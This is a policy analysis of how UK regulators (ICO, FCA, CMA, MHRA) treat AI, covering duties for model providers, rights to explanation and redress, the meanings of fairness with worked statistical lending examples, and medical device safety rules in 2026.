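But some properties belong to the model itself, including how easily hidden instructions in a document can manipulate it and whether it can help an attacker break into a computer network. A provider can test for these before release. It can also tell deployers about known weaknesses and planned updates without predicting every use. The objection is much stronger against a general safety certificate than against duties to test, report and disclose.

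Thresholds are a harder problem because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. The simplest way to identify powerful models is by training compute, the number of calculations performed in training, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could be matched two years later by one trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

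Parliament could let a regulator revise the figure, or it could base the duties on what a model can do in tests. Those tests would also need updating, and someone would have to decide how worrying a result must be to trigger the duties. Covering every general-purpose model, as the institute proposed for reporting, would remove the need for a threshold but would include small developers. Its report also acknowledged that openly released models are harder to control. Once people have downloaded a model, the provider cannot reliably correct or withdraw their copies.

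Finally, sector duties would remain. The clinic would still need evidence that its dosing tool works, and the bank would still owe its customers fair treatment. Opponents can fairly argue that rules on models would add another regulator. The effect on deployers' workload would depend on how the regulators used the new information. Deployers could avoid repeating some tests if the provider had to publish one set of results and the FCA, the MHRA and the ICO all accepted it. But if each regulator wanted the results in its own format, the law would create more duplication.

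That last objection is less persuasive against adding a few duties for providers than against replacing sector regulation, which few supporters of model rules propose. The strongest case is for requiring providers to disclose information that deployers need and only providers have. Requiring official approval before release is harder to justify on the supply-chain argument alone. Supporters of approval rely mainly on the dangers of the most capable models, including harm that could occur before any bank or hospital uses them.

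### UK legislation in December 2026

By early December 2026, Parliament had not created a common AI authority, imposed general duties on model providers or required regulators to have regard to the principles. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, did not mention an AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) observed that the government had instead put AI measures into wider reforms. For example, a Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition.

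The Regulating for Growth Bill, the measure with the broadest reach, would create "sandboxing" powers across the economy, letting companies test AI and other products in controlled conditions with fewer of the usual safeguards. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that industry groups welcomed the idea but said businesses still lacked clarity. Others were concerned about weaker safeguards and less parliamentary scrutiny. A sandbox could help regulators see where their rules obstruct a useful product, but it would not require them to interpret those rules in the same way as one another.

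Parliament and ministers have been readier to act on specific harms. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates offences concerning AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, and the government has announced it will bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act. The chatbot rules would apply directly to some model providers, but only for online safety. They would not require a provider to tell a bank how it tested a model, or compensate someone for poor financial advice.

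In October, the AI minister promised to act where necessary, but no broader AI bill had followed by early December. At that point, ministers wanted international agreement first.

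## What each regulator requires on transparency, explanation and redress

Contestability depends on transparency, because people cannot object to a result if they don't know that a system has assessed them. The four regulators have different reasons for wanting people to understand AI. The ICO wants a person to understand a decision well enough to challenge it, while the FCA wants customers to understand a financial product well enough to choose it. The CMA asks whether customers would act differently if they knew they were dealing with software. The MHRA mainly wants users of a medical device to know what it can and cannot do.

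### Data protection: an explanation of the decision itself

The UK GDPR used to prohibit organisations from making significant decisions about people by purely automated means unless a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed these rules from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The ICO described the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

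The new law changes less for loan applicants than for organisations that fitted none of the earlier exceptions and can now automate decisions. Lenders could often already use the contract or consent exception, and applicants could already ask for a human to review a refusal. The law adds an express duty to give people information about the decision.

The ICO sets out its interpretation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March. According to the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. Automatically refusing an online credit application meets these conditions, but recommending a film usually does not.

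The third condition is the hardest to apply. For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects each decision to be considered before it takes effect by a trained person who has the authority to change it, so checking a sample is not enough. A lender that decides 10,000 applications a month and spends five minutes reviewing each would need more than 800 hours of staff time a month. Many lenders will probably find it cheaper to automate and provide the safeguards.

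The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) lists three points at which organisations covered by the rules must inform people. When an organisation collects someone's data, it must tell them that it makes automated decisions, roughly how the system works and what the consequences could be. It must give the same information to anyone who asks for their data. When it makes a decision, it must explain that decision. In the ICO's example, an online retailer tells customers when they sign up that it will use their purchase history and a soft credit check to decide whether to offer credit. It then sends notifications explaining how particular purchases affect the terms.

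Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation has to explain its decision about the particular person and cannot simply repeat its privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. But not all of this detail is compulsory. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. A lender *must* give a concise rationale for the decision, and *should* list the contributing factors, disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result and keep an audit trail.

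Someone who objects can explain their view, get a human review and contest the outcome. The organisation must act on the request within one month, or three if the case is complex. The ICO expects the reviewer to see the original data and any new evidence, and to be able to change the result. It also suggests organisations track how often reviewers overturn decisions, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty.

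If the organisation refuses to change its decision, the person can complain to the ICO or go to court. The ICO can order the organisation to comply, but only a court can award compensation. Complaining to the ICO may also be ineffective in practice. In June 2026 critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

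The ICO has not yet settled its interpretation. Its consultation closed on 29 May and it planned to publish final guidance over the summer, but in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, it still described its AI and automated decision guidance as "forthcoming". Regulations that came into force in May also require it to write a statutory code, which the law firm Arnold & Porter expects in 2027. The firm's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the code into account, as will the ICO when enforcing the law. The duty to provide safeguards already applies, but the ICO could still change its view of what a good explanation contains.

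### Finance: clear communications and an ombudsman

No FCA rule requires firms to explain automated decisions to customers. The closest requirement is the Consumer Duty's "consumer understanding outcome", under which firms must communicate in a way that meets customers' needs, that the intended audience is likely to understand, and that helps them make timely and informed decisions. The Duty also requires firms to act in good faith and avoid foreseeable harm, two of the three general rules summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026). Small firms can meet the Duty in different ways, but the FCA expects the same standard of outcome from them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty*.

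This test is broader than the ICO's because it covers adverts, contract terms, chatbot answers and refusal letters, whether or not a person was involved. But it is narrower in asking whether customers in general are likely to understand a message, so a lender could send clear refusal letters without giving anyone the particular reason for their refusal. It also does not expressly require firms to disclose that they use AI. In *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026), the law firm Linklaters thought only that the Duty "could steer" firms towards doing so.

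Partly because of that uncertainty, the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on consumer protection and AI by the end of 2026 (also reported by Linklaters). Sheldon Mills's review left the Duty unchanged, but A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply existing rules (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). In November, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations about AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The FCA warned firms to communicate transparently about these products (O'Hanlon, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026), partly because agents can blur the protections customers have for their money and data, according to Albu's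 *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

Finance is much stronger on redress. A firm normally has eight weeks to give its final answer to a complaint. A customer who is unhappy with the answer, or has had none by then, can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what would be fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and the decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The customer doesn't have to prove that the firm used AI, find the flaw in its model or hire a lawyer.

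The ombudsman route matters especially because customers cannot sue a firm merely for breaching the Consumer Duty. The ombudsman can review how a lender treated an applicant, but lenders can still make a commercial judgement about whom to lend to, so an applicant is more likely to get compensation or a fresh assessment than a loan. The service also covers only certain financial firms and activities, so it excludes a general chatbot that gives poor financial advice.

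### Consumer law: telling customers they are dealing with AI

The CMA's main advice is in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026. It says businesses should tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. A shop might not need to label software that sorts emails into folders, but it would have a much stronger reason to label an AI sales assistant that has a human name and photograph, because customers might trust its recommendations more if they took it for a person.

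The CMA also tells businesses not to exaggerate what their AI can do. A comparison site that uses an AI agent to find cheap deals should also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and whether it has links with suppliers. These details help shoppers decide whether to look elsewhere, so they are more useful than a description of the algorithm.

Consumer law gives shoppers no general right to an explanation of why an AI agent refused a refund or recommended a product. They keep their ordinary rights, such as the right to return faulty goods, and the business must honour those rights whether a person or an AI agent handles the request. If it doesn't, shoppers can complain to the business or take it to court. The CMA can require companies to compensate customers, but it pursues cases that affect many consumers and doesn't settle individual disputes.

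### Medical devices: information for the people who use them

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, manufacturers must supply the information users need to operate a device safely, including instructions and warnings. For a hospital system that reads scans, the user is normally a clinician. The information is intended for patients only if they use the device themselves, as with an app that checks photographs of moles.

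The MHRA goes further in the voluntary transparency principles for machine-learning devices that it agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada in June 2024. They cover clinicians, patients and those who choose devices for hospitals. Manufacturers should describe a device's purpose, how its output fits into care, how well it performs and for whom, and its known biases and limitations. When that information is available, they should also explain how the device reaches a result. The principles recommend giving information when it is most useful, for example through an on-screen warning if a scan comes from a type of patient who was rare in the training data.

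Bird & Bird describe these principles as good practice, and at the time of their survey the government had made no binding changes to the regulations to deal with AI. With the words "when available", the principles allow a manufacturer to sell a device whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, provided that users know how it performs. This is sensible for a device that detects tumours reliably, but it means that a manufacturer can satisfy the MHRA's version of transparency without explaining any particular result.

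Patients have no individual right under the medical device rules to contest a device's output. They can report a suspected fault through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and the MHRA can investigate, warn hospitals or remove the device from the market. These steps may protect later patients, but the scheme doesn't review the reporting patient's diagnosis or pay compensation.

### A declined loan and a missed diagnosis

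Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, and the lender's system refuses her because it has wrongly linked her to a default by the previous tenant at her address. No employee looks at the application. The lender must explain the decision, and if the explanation mentions the default, she can see the mistake and send proof. An employee with the power to reverse the refusal must then review the case within a month. If the lender won't correct the error, she can complain to the ombudsman.

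Suppose a man has a chest X-ray. The hospital's AI system finds no sign of cancer, and a radiologist looks at the image and agrees. Eleven months later, a second scan shows a tumour, and a specialist notices that it was visible in the first image.

Unlike the woman, who knew at once that something had gone wrong, the man received what looked like good news and had no reason to challenge it. The rules on automated decisions do not apply to his case because the radiologist was meaningfully involved. He can ask for his medical records, but he has no specific right to learn what the software found or how much the radiologist relied on it.

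In England, the Care Quality Commission enforces a legal "duty of candour". Once staff realise that an error has seriously harmed a patient, the hospital must tell the patient, give an account of the facts it knows and apologise. The account should mention the AI system if staff know that it contributed, but they will know this only if someone has checked its output.

He can complain to the hospital and then to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which can recommend compensation but cannot order it. To win damages in court, he would have to show that his care fell below an acceptable professional standard and that the delay made his condition worse. He could try to sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't require proof of negligence for defective products, but it's uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Act.

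If the hospital removed the radiologist and no other human was meaningfully involved in the decision, the patient would have the same right to an explanation and review as the loan applicant. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved. Because the system uses health data, the hospital would also need the patient's explicit consent or have to meet another of the ICO's listed conditions, such as legal authority combined with a substantial public interest.

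| | Automated loan refusal | Scan read by AI and a radiologist | Automated hospital triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the person know there is something to challenge? | Yes, immediately | Usually only after further tests | Only if told their priority or if their condition worsens |
| Right to an explanation of this particular result under data protection law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for the organisation | One month for a review, eight weeks for a complaint | No fixed deadline for a full answer to a complaint | One month for a review |
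| Independent body for individual complaints | Financial Ombudsman Service, which can bind the lender | Health ombudsman, which can only recommend | Health ombudsman, or the ICO on data protection |
| Main test for compensation | Whether the lender treated the applicant fairly | Whether negligent care caused harm | Negligence, or a data protection breach that caused damage |

A patient can have a stronger right to an explanation when no clinician has checked the result. The reason is that a clinician who checks it is supposed to catch the software's mistakes and can answer questions about the diagnosis. But a radiologist who has looked at hundreds of correct AI results may start to trust the software too readily, leaving the patient with neither an effective check nor a right to see what the software found. The right to review within a month also does little for a patient whom a system has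 wrongly sent to the back of an emergency queue.

### Difference, conflict, duplication and gap

Most of the differences are like the one between the ICO's one-month deadline and the FCA's eight-week one. A lender can write a refusal letter that gives the individual reasons the ICO asks for in language that satisfies the FCA.

The CMA and the ICO also differ on human review, but this is less obvious because they use similar words to mean different things. The CMA advises businesses to keep a human in the loop, and its examples have someone with suitable experience regularly review the AI agent's work. A retailer could follow this advice by checking 50 conversations a week. If the agent also decides who gets credit, those checks won't count as meaningful human involvement for the ICO, and they won't replace the review that a refused customer can request. The retailer can satisfy both regulators,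 but only if it realises that following the CMA's advice doesn't meet the ICO's test.

The published requirements don't clearly conflict. The closest case involves frozen bank accounts. The ICO thinks automatically freezing an account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, which the bank would have to explain. But under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff can commit an offence by telling a customer about a money-laundering report if this could harm an investigation. A bank can probably tell the customer about the freeze and how to request a review without mentioning the report, but this would not be a full explanation. The ICO's draft chapter on safeguards doesn't discuss this case, and it would help banks if the final version did.

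Duplication is more common. If the woman who was refused a loan writes "this default isn't mine, please look again", her message may be a request for human review, a financial complaint and a data protection complaint all at once. The lender has a month to act on the first, eight weeks to answer the second and, under a duty that took effect in June 2026, 30 days to acknowledge the third. It can investigate the facts once, but it may have to record the case in several ways and tell her about two outside bodies. *AI Regulation* (2023) describes the workshops that the DRCF's members have held and the articles they have published on what transparency means in each of their remits. A model refusal letter and a single complaints process that both regulators accepted would be more useful to a lender.

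The gaps are more serious for the people affected. One is that people have no right to an explanation when AI strongly influences a decision but a human makes it. This affects patients most, because clinicians take part in most diagnoses. It can also affect a borrower whose loan officer nearly always follows the software's score. The borrower can go to the ombudsman, who can question the lender, but a patient may have to start a negligence claim to get a full account of what happened.

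People may also have a right without knowing about it. According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO's research on recruitment found that many employers were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement and without properly telling candidates. Several employers did not realise or accept that they were doing so. Those candidates had the same legal right to a review as the loan applicant, but little chance of using it. Even people who look up their rights may be misled, because the ICO's page for the public, *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, refers to "a right to prevent automated processing" in many circumstances. That wording fits the old prohibition better than the new right to challenge a decision afterwards.

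## What each regulator means by fairness

A lender can explain every refusal clearly and review every complaint on time, yet still refuse one ethnic group far more often than another. Explanations help people find mistakes in their own cases, but detecting this kind of disparity requires comparing outcomes across groups. Whether a regulator expects firms to make that comparison depends on what fairness means in the law it enforces.

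### Four laws, four meanings

The ICO applies fairness to the use of personal data. According to its *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, an organisation should handle data in ways people reasonably expect and avoid using it in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. A supermarket that sold its loyalty-card records to a life insurer would probably fail the first part, even if the insurer treated every group alike, because shoppers don't expect their groceries to affect their premiums. A bank that uses salary records to assess a loan does what applicants expect, but it would fail the second part if its model gave women lower scores without justification.

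The FCA judges fairness by what customers receive. Under the Consumer Duty, a good outcome includes fair value, meaning a price that is reasonable compared with the benefits. If an insurer sells phone cover for £60 a year and pays out an average of £5 per customer, the product is probably poor value even though everyone pays the same. Firms may charge customers different prices, provided they consider whether each group gets fair value.

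The FCA has gone further in home and motor insurance, where since January 2022 it has prohibited insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. A pricing model that identified customers who never shop around and raised their renewal quotes would break that rule, even if it didn't use race or sex.

The FCA also expects firms to take particular care with vulnerable customers. In a joint statement, the FCA and ICO (2026) describe them as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Bereavement, illness or a low income can make someone vulnerable in this way. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers together as one of the three main areas of the FCA's October guidance on AI.

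The CMA uses "fairness" in two ways, one of them in consumer law. There, a practice is unfair if it misleads or pressures people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, even if it treats every group equally. A sales chatbot that invents a deadline to hurry a buyer is misleading, and one that keeps obstructing a customer who wants to cancel may be aggressive.

In competition policy, the CMA is concerned with fairness between firms. "Fair dealing" is one of the principles for foundation models that it proposed in September 2023 and revised in April 2024. The others are access to inputs such as data and computing power, a diversity of models, choice for customers, transparency about a model's limits, and accountability for its outputs. The principles are not law, but they indicate which conduct the CMA may investigate. The DRCF's *Fairness in AI* explains that fair dealing rules out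 anti-competitive conduct such as "self-preferencing", in which a company's recommendation system favours its own products. This can harm rival businesses even if customers are satisfied.

The main law the MHRA enforces contains no general duty of fairness. It requires a medical device to perform as its manufacturer intends without compromising patients' safety, and a device that works for only some of its intended patients doesn't meet that standard. In 2021 the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts agreed principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is that data should adequately represent the intended patients, including by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

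A manufacturer that tested a skin-cancer app only on light skin could respond by claiming only that the app works on light skin. That would be honest and safer than claiming too much, but people with darker skin would still have no app. The device rules can't make the manufacturer develop a good app for them, although they can stop it from selling them a poor one.

### Where the Equality Act applies

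The Equality Act 2010 covers employers and service providers across Great Britain, including banks, shops and hospitals. Its main enforcer is the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), rather than any of the four regulators. The Act protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation.

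Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. AI often raises concerns about indirect discrimination because a model can use other data as a substitute for a characteristic its developers removed. In one of the ICO's examples, a model recommends redundancies based partly on working hours. If more women than men in that sector work part time, the model may discriminate against women even if it has no data on sex.

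A difference in outcomes between groups is therefore not automatically unlawful. A bank whose model gives women lower credit scores might be able to justify this under the Equality Act. The bank would also have to comply with data protection law, and the ICO warns that complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

The Act also has exceptions for particular industries. A car insurer may charge a 19-year-old more than a 50-year-old if it relies on relevant information about risk, but it may not charge men more than women because of their sex. The Act doesn't protect people for being poor or recently bereaved, but the Consumer Duty can. If a device misses more cancers in Black patients, the MHRA can act against the manufacturer, and a patient may have a discrimination claim against the hospital. But people can only bring a claim if they discover the problem, and the Joint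 Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't know AI is affecting them.

### Three statistical tests

Computer scientists have tried to make fairness between groups measurable. RStudio's *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (2021) distinguishes a technical view, in which an algorithm is fair if it behaves the same way for every group, from a societal view, in which it is fair if it doesn't discriminate. Researchers have proposed several definitions of "the same way". The three most common are below, applied to a lender with two groups of applicants, A and B. P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

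- Equal selection rates: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B), and P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B). The lender is equally likely to refuse a good borrower from either group, and equally likely to approve a bad one.
- Calibration: P(repays | score s, A) = P(repays | score s, B) = s. Of the people whom the model gives a 95% chance of repaying, 95% do repay, whichever group they belong to.

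A lender usually can't pass all three tests if the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group than another would repay a loan.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply. The model gives each applicant a score of 95% or 50%, and the lender approves those who score 95%.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who would repay | 86 | 68 |
| Approved | 80, of whom 76 repay | 40, of whom 38 repay |
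| Refused | 20, of whom 10 would have repaid | 60, of whom 30 would have repaid |
| Selection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Good borrowers refused | 10 of 86 (12%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Bad borrowers approved | 4 of 14 (29%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 95% | 95% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the lender fails the other two tests. A good borrower from group B is almost four times as likely to be refused as one from group A.

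The lender could equalise selection rates by approving 40 more people from group B, all with scores of 50%. About 20 of them would default, so 58 of the 80 approved borrowers in group B would repay (72.5%), compared with 76 of 80 in group A (95%).

A more accurate model wouldn't remove the problem. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, and f the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. Then:

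share of approved borrowers who repay = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

In group A, p is 0.86, t is 76/86 and f is 4/14, so 95% of approved borrowers repay. Suppose a new model had the same t and f in group B, where p is 0.68. The error rates would match, but only 87% of approved borrowers in group B would repay. The selection rates would also differ, at 80% for group A and 69% for group B. A model that made no mistakes would pass the other two tests but fail the test of equal selection rates, because it would approve 86% of group A and 68% of group B. A model can pass all three tests if the two base rates are equal.

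Real lenders rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can count approvals by group, but they have to estimate part of the error rates.

Some gaps have causes other than this mathematical limit. The ICO describes a bank whose model underrates women because its training data contains few female borrowers. More data about women could make the model more accurate and fairer. Base rates may also reflect past discrimination, for example if employers paid one group less. A calibrated score would then predict defaults correctly but prolong that group's disadvantage.

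### What the regulators ask firms to measure

None of the four regulators prescribes any of these tests. The ICO acknowledges that some measures conflict and leaves organisations to choose according to the context and the law. It also warns that some technical remedies may contradict discrimination law. If A and B in the lender example were ethnic groups, for instance, approving people in group B with a score of 50% while refusing people in group A with the same score would probably be direct discrimination.

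The ICO is more specific about procedure. It tells organisations to document and justify their approach, decide how much variation they will tolerate, and set a limit beyond which they stop using the system. For recruitment, it suggests considering monthly bias reviews, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. It also advises organisations that buy a model to ask the supplier which demographic groups were in the training data and what fairness tests it has run. But a supplier's test on the general population may reveal little about how fairly the model treats a particular bank's applicants.

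The FCA expects firms to check whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes, find out why and act where necessary. In an example from the FCA and ICO statement, a lender compared its refusals with the support needs that applicants had declared, and found that its system was automatically declining many people with mobility needs. The lender reviewed the rule responsible, which rejected applicants whose main income was benefits. The difference in selection rates was a useful warning, although it didn't by itself prove that the rule was unfair.

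Whether a firm appears to treat customers fairly can depend on what it measures. The FCA's mortgage study, *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, reported no evidence that prices differed because of demographic characteristics alone, but it could not rule out unfairness in which products were available to different groups. A lender could charge every approved borrower a fair rate and still unfairly refuse many applicants.

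The FCA has also studied bias in machine learning, including for vulnerable customers, but CMS points out that its December 2024 research note is not guidance for firms. The FCA's *A pilot study into bias in natural language processing* found that existing techniques could remove only some of the gender and ethnicity bias in the numerical representations of words that language models use. Firms using the methods the FCA tested could not have complied with a rule requiring them to remove all such bias.

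The MHRA's approach is closest to equal error rates. Manufacturers commonly report a device's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A skin-cancer tool that detected 95% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin would miss melanomas four times as often on dark skin. Equal selection rates would be a poor test because melanoma is much more common in people with light skin, so the tool should refer more of them. The MHRA sets no general limit on how far sensitivity may differ between groups.

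These tests are least useful to the CMA. It usually asks how a practice affects the average consumer or, if the practice affects a vulnerable group, an average member of that group. A misleading advert is unlawful even if it misleads men and women equally.

These differences are mostly sensible. The number of missed cancers is a more useful measure of a diagnostic tool than the number of referrals, and a lender that ignored the chance of repayment would harm borrowers as well as itself. But a firm can choose the test on which it looks best. The ICO partly addresses this by requiring firms to justify their choice, and the requirement would be more effective if firms also had to report their results on the tests they rejected.

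### Checking for bias with ethnicity and health data

Testing for group fairness requires knowing or estimating who belongs to each group. But data protection law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. A lender that wants to check for ethnic discrimination may therefore seem to face a conflict between fairness testing and data protection.

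The restriction doesn't apply to every characteristic. The ICO notes that a firm can test for bias by age without using special category data. Ethnicity is special category data, so to test by it the firm needs a condition from Article 9 of the UK GDPR as well as the ordinary legal basis for using personal data. No Article 9 condition deals specifically with checking AI for bias, so the firm has to find one that fits.

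Organisations can often use sensitive personal data to test AI for discrimination under a data protection condition that covers monitoring equality of opportunity. In the ICO's example, an employer relies on this condition to ask a sample of applicants about their religious beliefs, so it can check whether its CV-scoring software disadvantages people of certain religions. An organisation using the condition will normally need a written policy explaining how it protects the data. If it originally collected the data for another purpose, it must also check whether the new use is compatible with that purpose, and may need fresh consent.

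The ICO treats a deliberate inference about ethnicity as special category data even if the guess is wrong, so these rules still apply to guessing people's ethnicity from their names and postcodes.

The FCA and ICO say in their joint statement that firms need not systematically collect or create data on protected characteristics to meet the FCA's monitoring requirements. Firms that already hold such data should use it, where possible, to compare outcomes. A lender can follow both regulators by using the ethnicity data it has under a suitable condition for processing it, or by monitoring other evidence if it has none.

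Medical device manufacturers have a stronger reason to obtain the data, because the MHRA's principles call for datasets that represent the intended patients. They also have more legal routes to it. The UK GDPR has conditions that permit its use for health care, scientific research and public health, and the public health condition expressly mentions the quality and safety of medical devices. Manufacturers still have to respect medical confidentiality and may struggle with records that omit patients' ethnicity, but data protection law does not prohibit them from gathering the evidence the MHRA asks for.

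The law is stricter when a firm uses the data to make decisions about individuals than when it uses the data to test a system. The ICO gives the example of recruitment software that uses information about applicants' disabilities to account for how these affect their other answers. This may help the employer avoid indirect discrimination, but the equality-monitoring condition doesn't cover it. If the software makes a significant decision alone, the employer needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition together with a contractual need or legal authority, as Leiu explains. If an applicant refuses consent and no other condition applies, the employer could have a human recruiter consider the adjustment instead. This is slower and still requires a lawful basis for using the information, but it usually lets the employer comply with both equality and data protection law.

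The suspected conflict between the FCA and the ICO is mostly a difference in what they expect, but those expectations leave a gap. A lender that has never collected ethnicity data can meet the FCA's monitoring expectations without discovering that it refuses Black applicants too often. The ICO expects the lender to assess the risk of discrimination, but doesn't say that it must collect ethnicity data to do so. This kind of hidden disadvantage has raised concern before. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Potential bias in firms' use of consumer data* records that in March 2023 the panel commissioned research into biased outcomes, after Citizens Advice reported on a possible "ethnicity penalty" in insurance.

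Asking applicants to volunteer their ethnicity doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose 400 of a lender's applicants are Black and one in ten answers the question, leaving the lender 40 people to study. If it refused 30% of them, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the lender could easily miss a ten-point gap in refusal rates. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't.

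Firms may believe the rules are more restrictive than they are. In a survey, 33% of firms saw data protection as a constraint on adopting AI and 20% saw FCA regulation as one, according to A&O Shearman's *FCA and ICO collaborate to support responsible AI Innovation* (2025). At a roundtable that May, the FCA and ICO heard very little about specific regulations hindering adoption. This suggests that clearer guidance may help more than changing the law, though the discussion concerned AI generally and doesn't prove that bias testing is easy.

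### The DRCF's fairness workshops

The DRCF has tried to provide some of that clarity. It says the EHRC, the energy regulator Ofgem and the Bank of England joined its workshops on fairness and transparency. It published its account of fairness on 15 April 2024 (DRCF, *Just published*, 2024).

The participants found that fairness sometimes means giving people the same outcomes and sometimes treating them the same way, even if the outcomes differ. They also found that regulators can struggle to identify bias when a model combines many related pieces of information. The DRCF set out the existing duties of its four members but did not adopt a common definition of fairness or a common statistical test.

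Ofcom has no direct power to regulate fairness in AI, but it has a voluntary framework for fair treatment of phone, broadband and pay-TV customers. In its research on personalised pricing, most participants thought the practice unfair and worried that companies would not explain how they set prices. The FCA's fair value rules allow firms to charge customers different prices in many circumstances. A company selling both insurance and broadband could comply with the FCA's rules and still set prices that Ofcom's research participants would consider unfair.

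The DRCF did not work through such a case, though it planned to test its understanding of fairness on individual case studies. These would be more useful to firms than another list of duties. The DRCF also did not cover the MHRA, which is not a member, so its account omits differences in how well medical devices work for different patients.

The 2026 statement on vulnerable customers comes closer to that, because it answers a practical question about the data that firms need to collect. But the FCA and ICO did not specify which Article 9 condition a lender should use to compare outcomes by ethnicity. Their example conditions concern safeguarding people at risk and protecting their economic well-being. The lender has to find the equality-monitoring condition in the ICO's separate AI guidance. The fairness chapter of that guidance, *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (March 2023), is under review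 because of the 2025 Act.

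## What each regulator requires on safety, and who answers for a bought-in model

A lender's fairness tests apply only to the model it tested. If the supplier later replaces that model, the lender may start treating customers differently without changing anything itself. Tests of accuracy and security go out of date in the same way. The MHRA deals with this mainly by requiring evidence about a product before sale, and the PRA by supervising how a bank manages its models. The ICO requires organisations to assess the risks to people's data in advance, and the CMA holds businesses responsible for what their AI does to customers.

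### Medical devices: evidence before sale

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 sort most devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device declares that the device meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. In the higher classes, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA has authorised to assess devices and their makers. Software intended for direct diagnosis is generally in class IIa or above, but some other medical software is still in class I. In 2022 the government said it planned to move more medical software into higher classes.

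In every class, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device does what it is sold to do. The maker of a system that looks for tumours on X-rays could run it on old X-rays from patients whose later diagnosis is known, and count the tumours it missed. A high score on a general test of AI ability would not be enough, because it wouldn't show how well the system finds tumours in those patients or with the scanners used on them.

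The evidence covers the version that the manufacturer tested. A manufacturer that plans a substantial change has to tell its approved body and may have to wait for a new assessment, which can be slow for software that it could improve every month. In October 2023 the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts therefore agreed principles for "predetermined change control plans", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. For example, it might propose to retrain its tumour detector each year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The British version of these principles is voluntary.

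The plans suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model. They help much less when a supplier changes a bought-in model without warning, because the manufacturer can't set limits on a change it doesn't know about. The safest course is to run a copy nobody else can alter, or to fix the version by contract.

The manufacturer's duties continue after sale. Stricter rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025 require it to collect and analyse evidence of how its devices perform in use. It must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days, and sooner if someone has died or the public is at risk.

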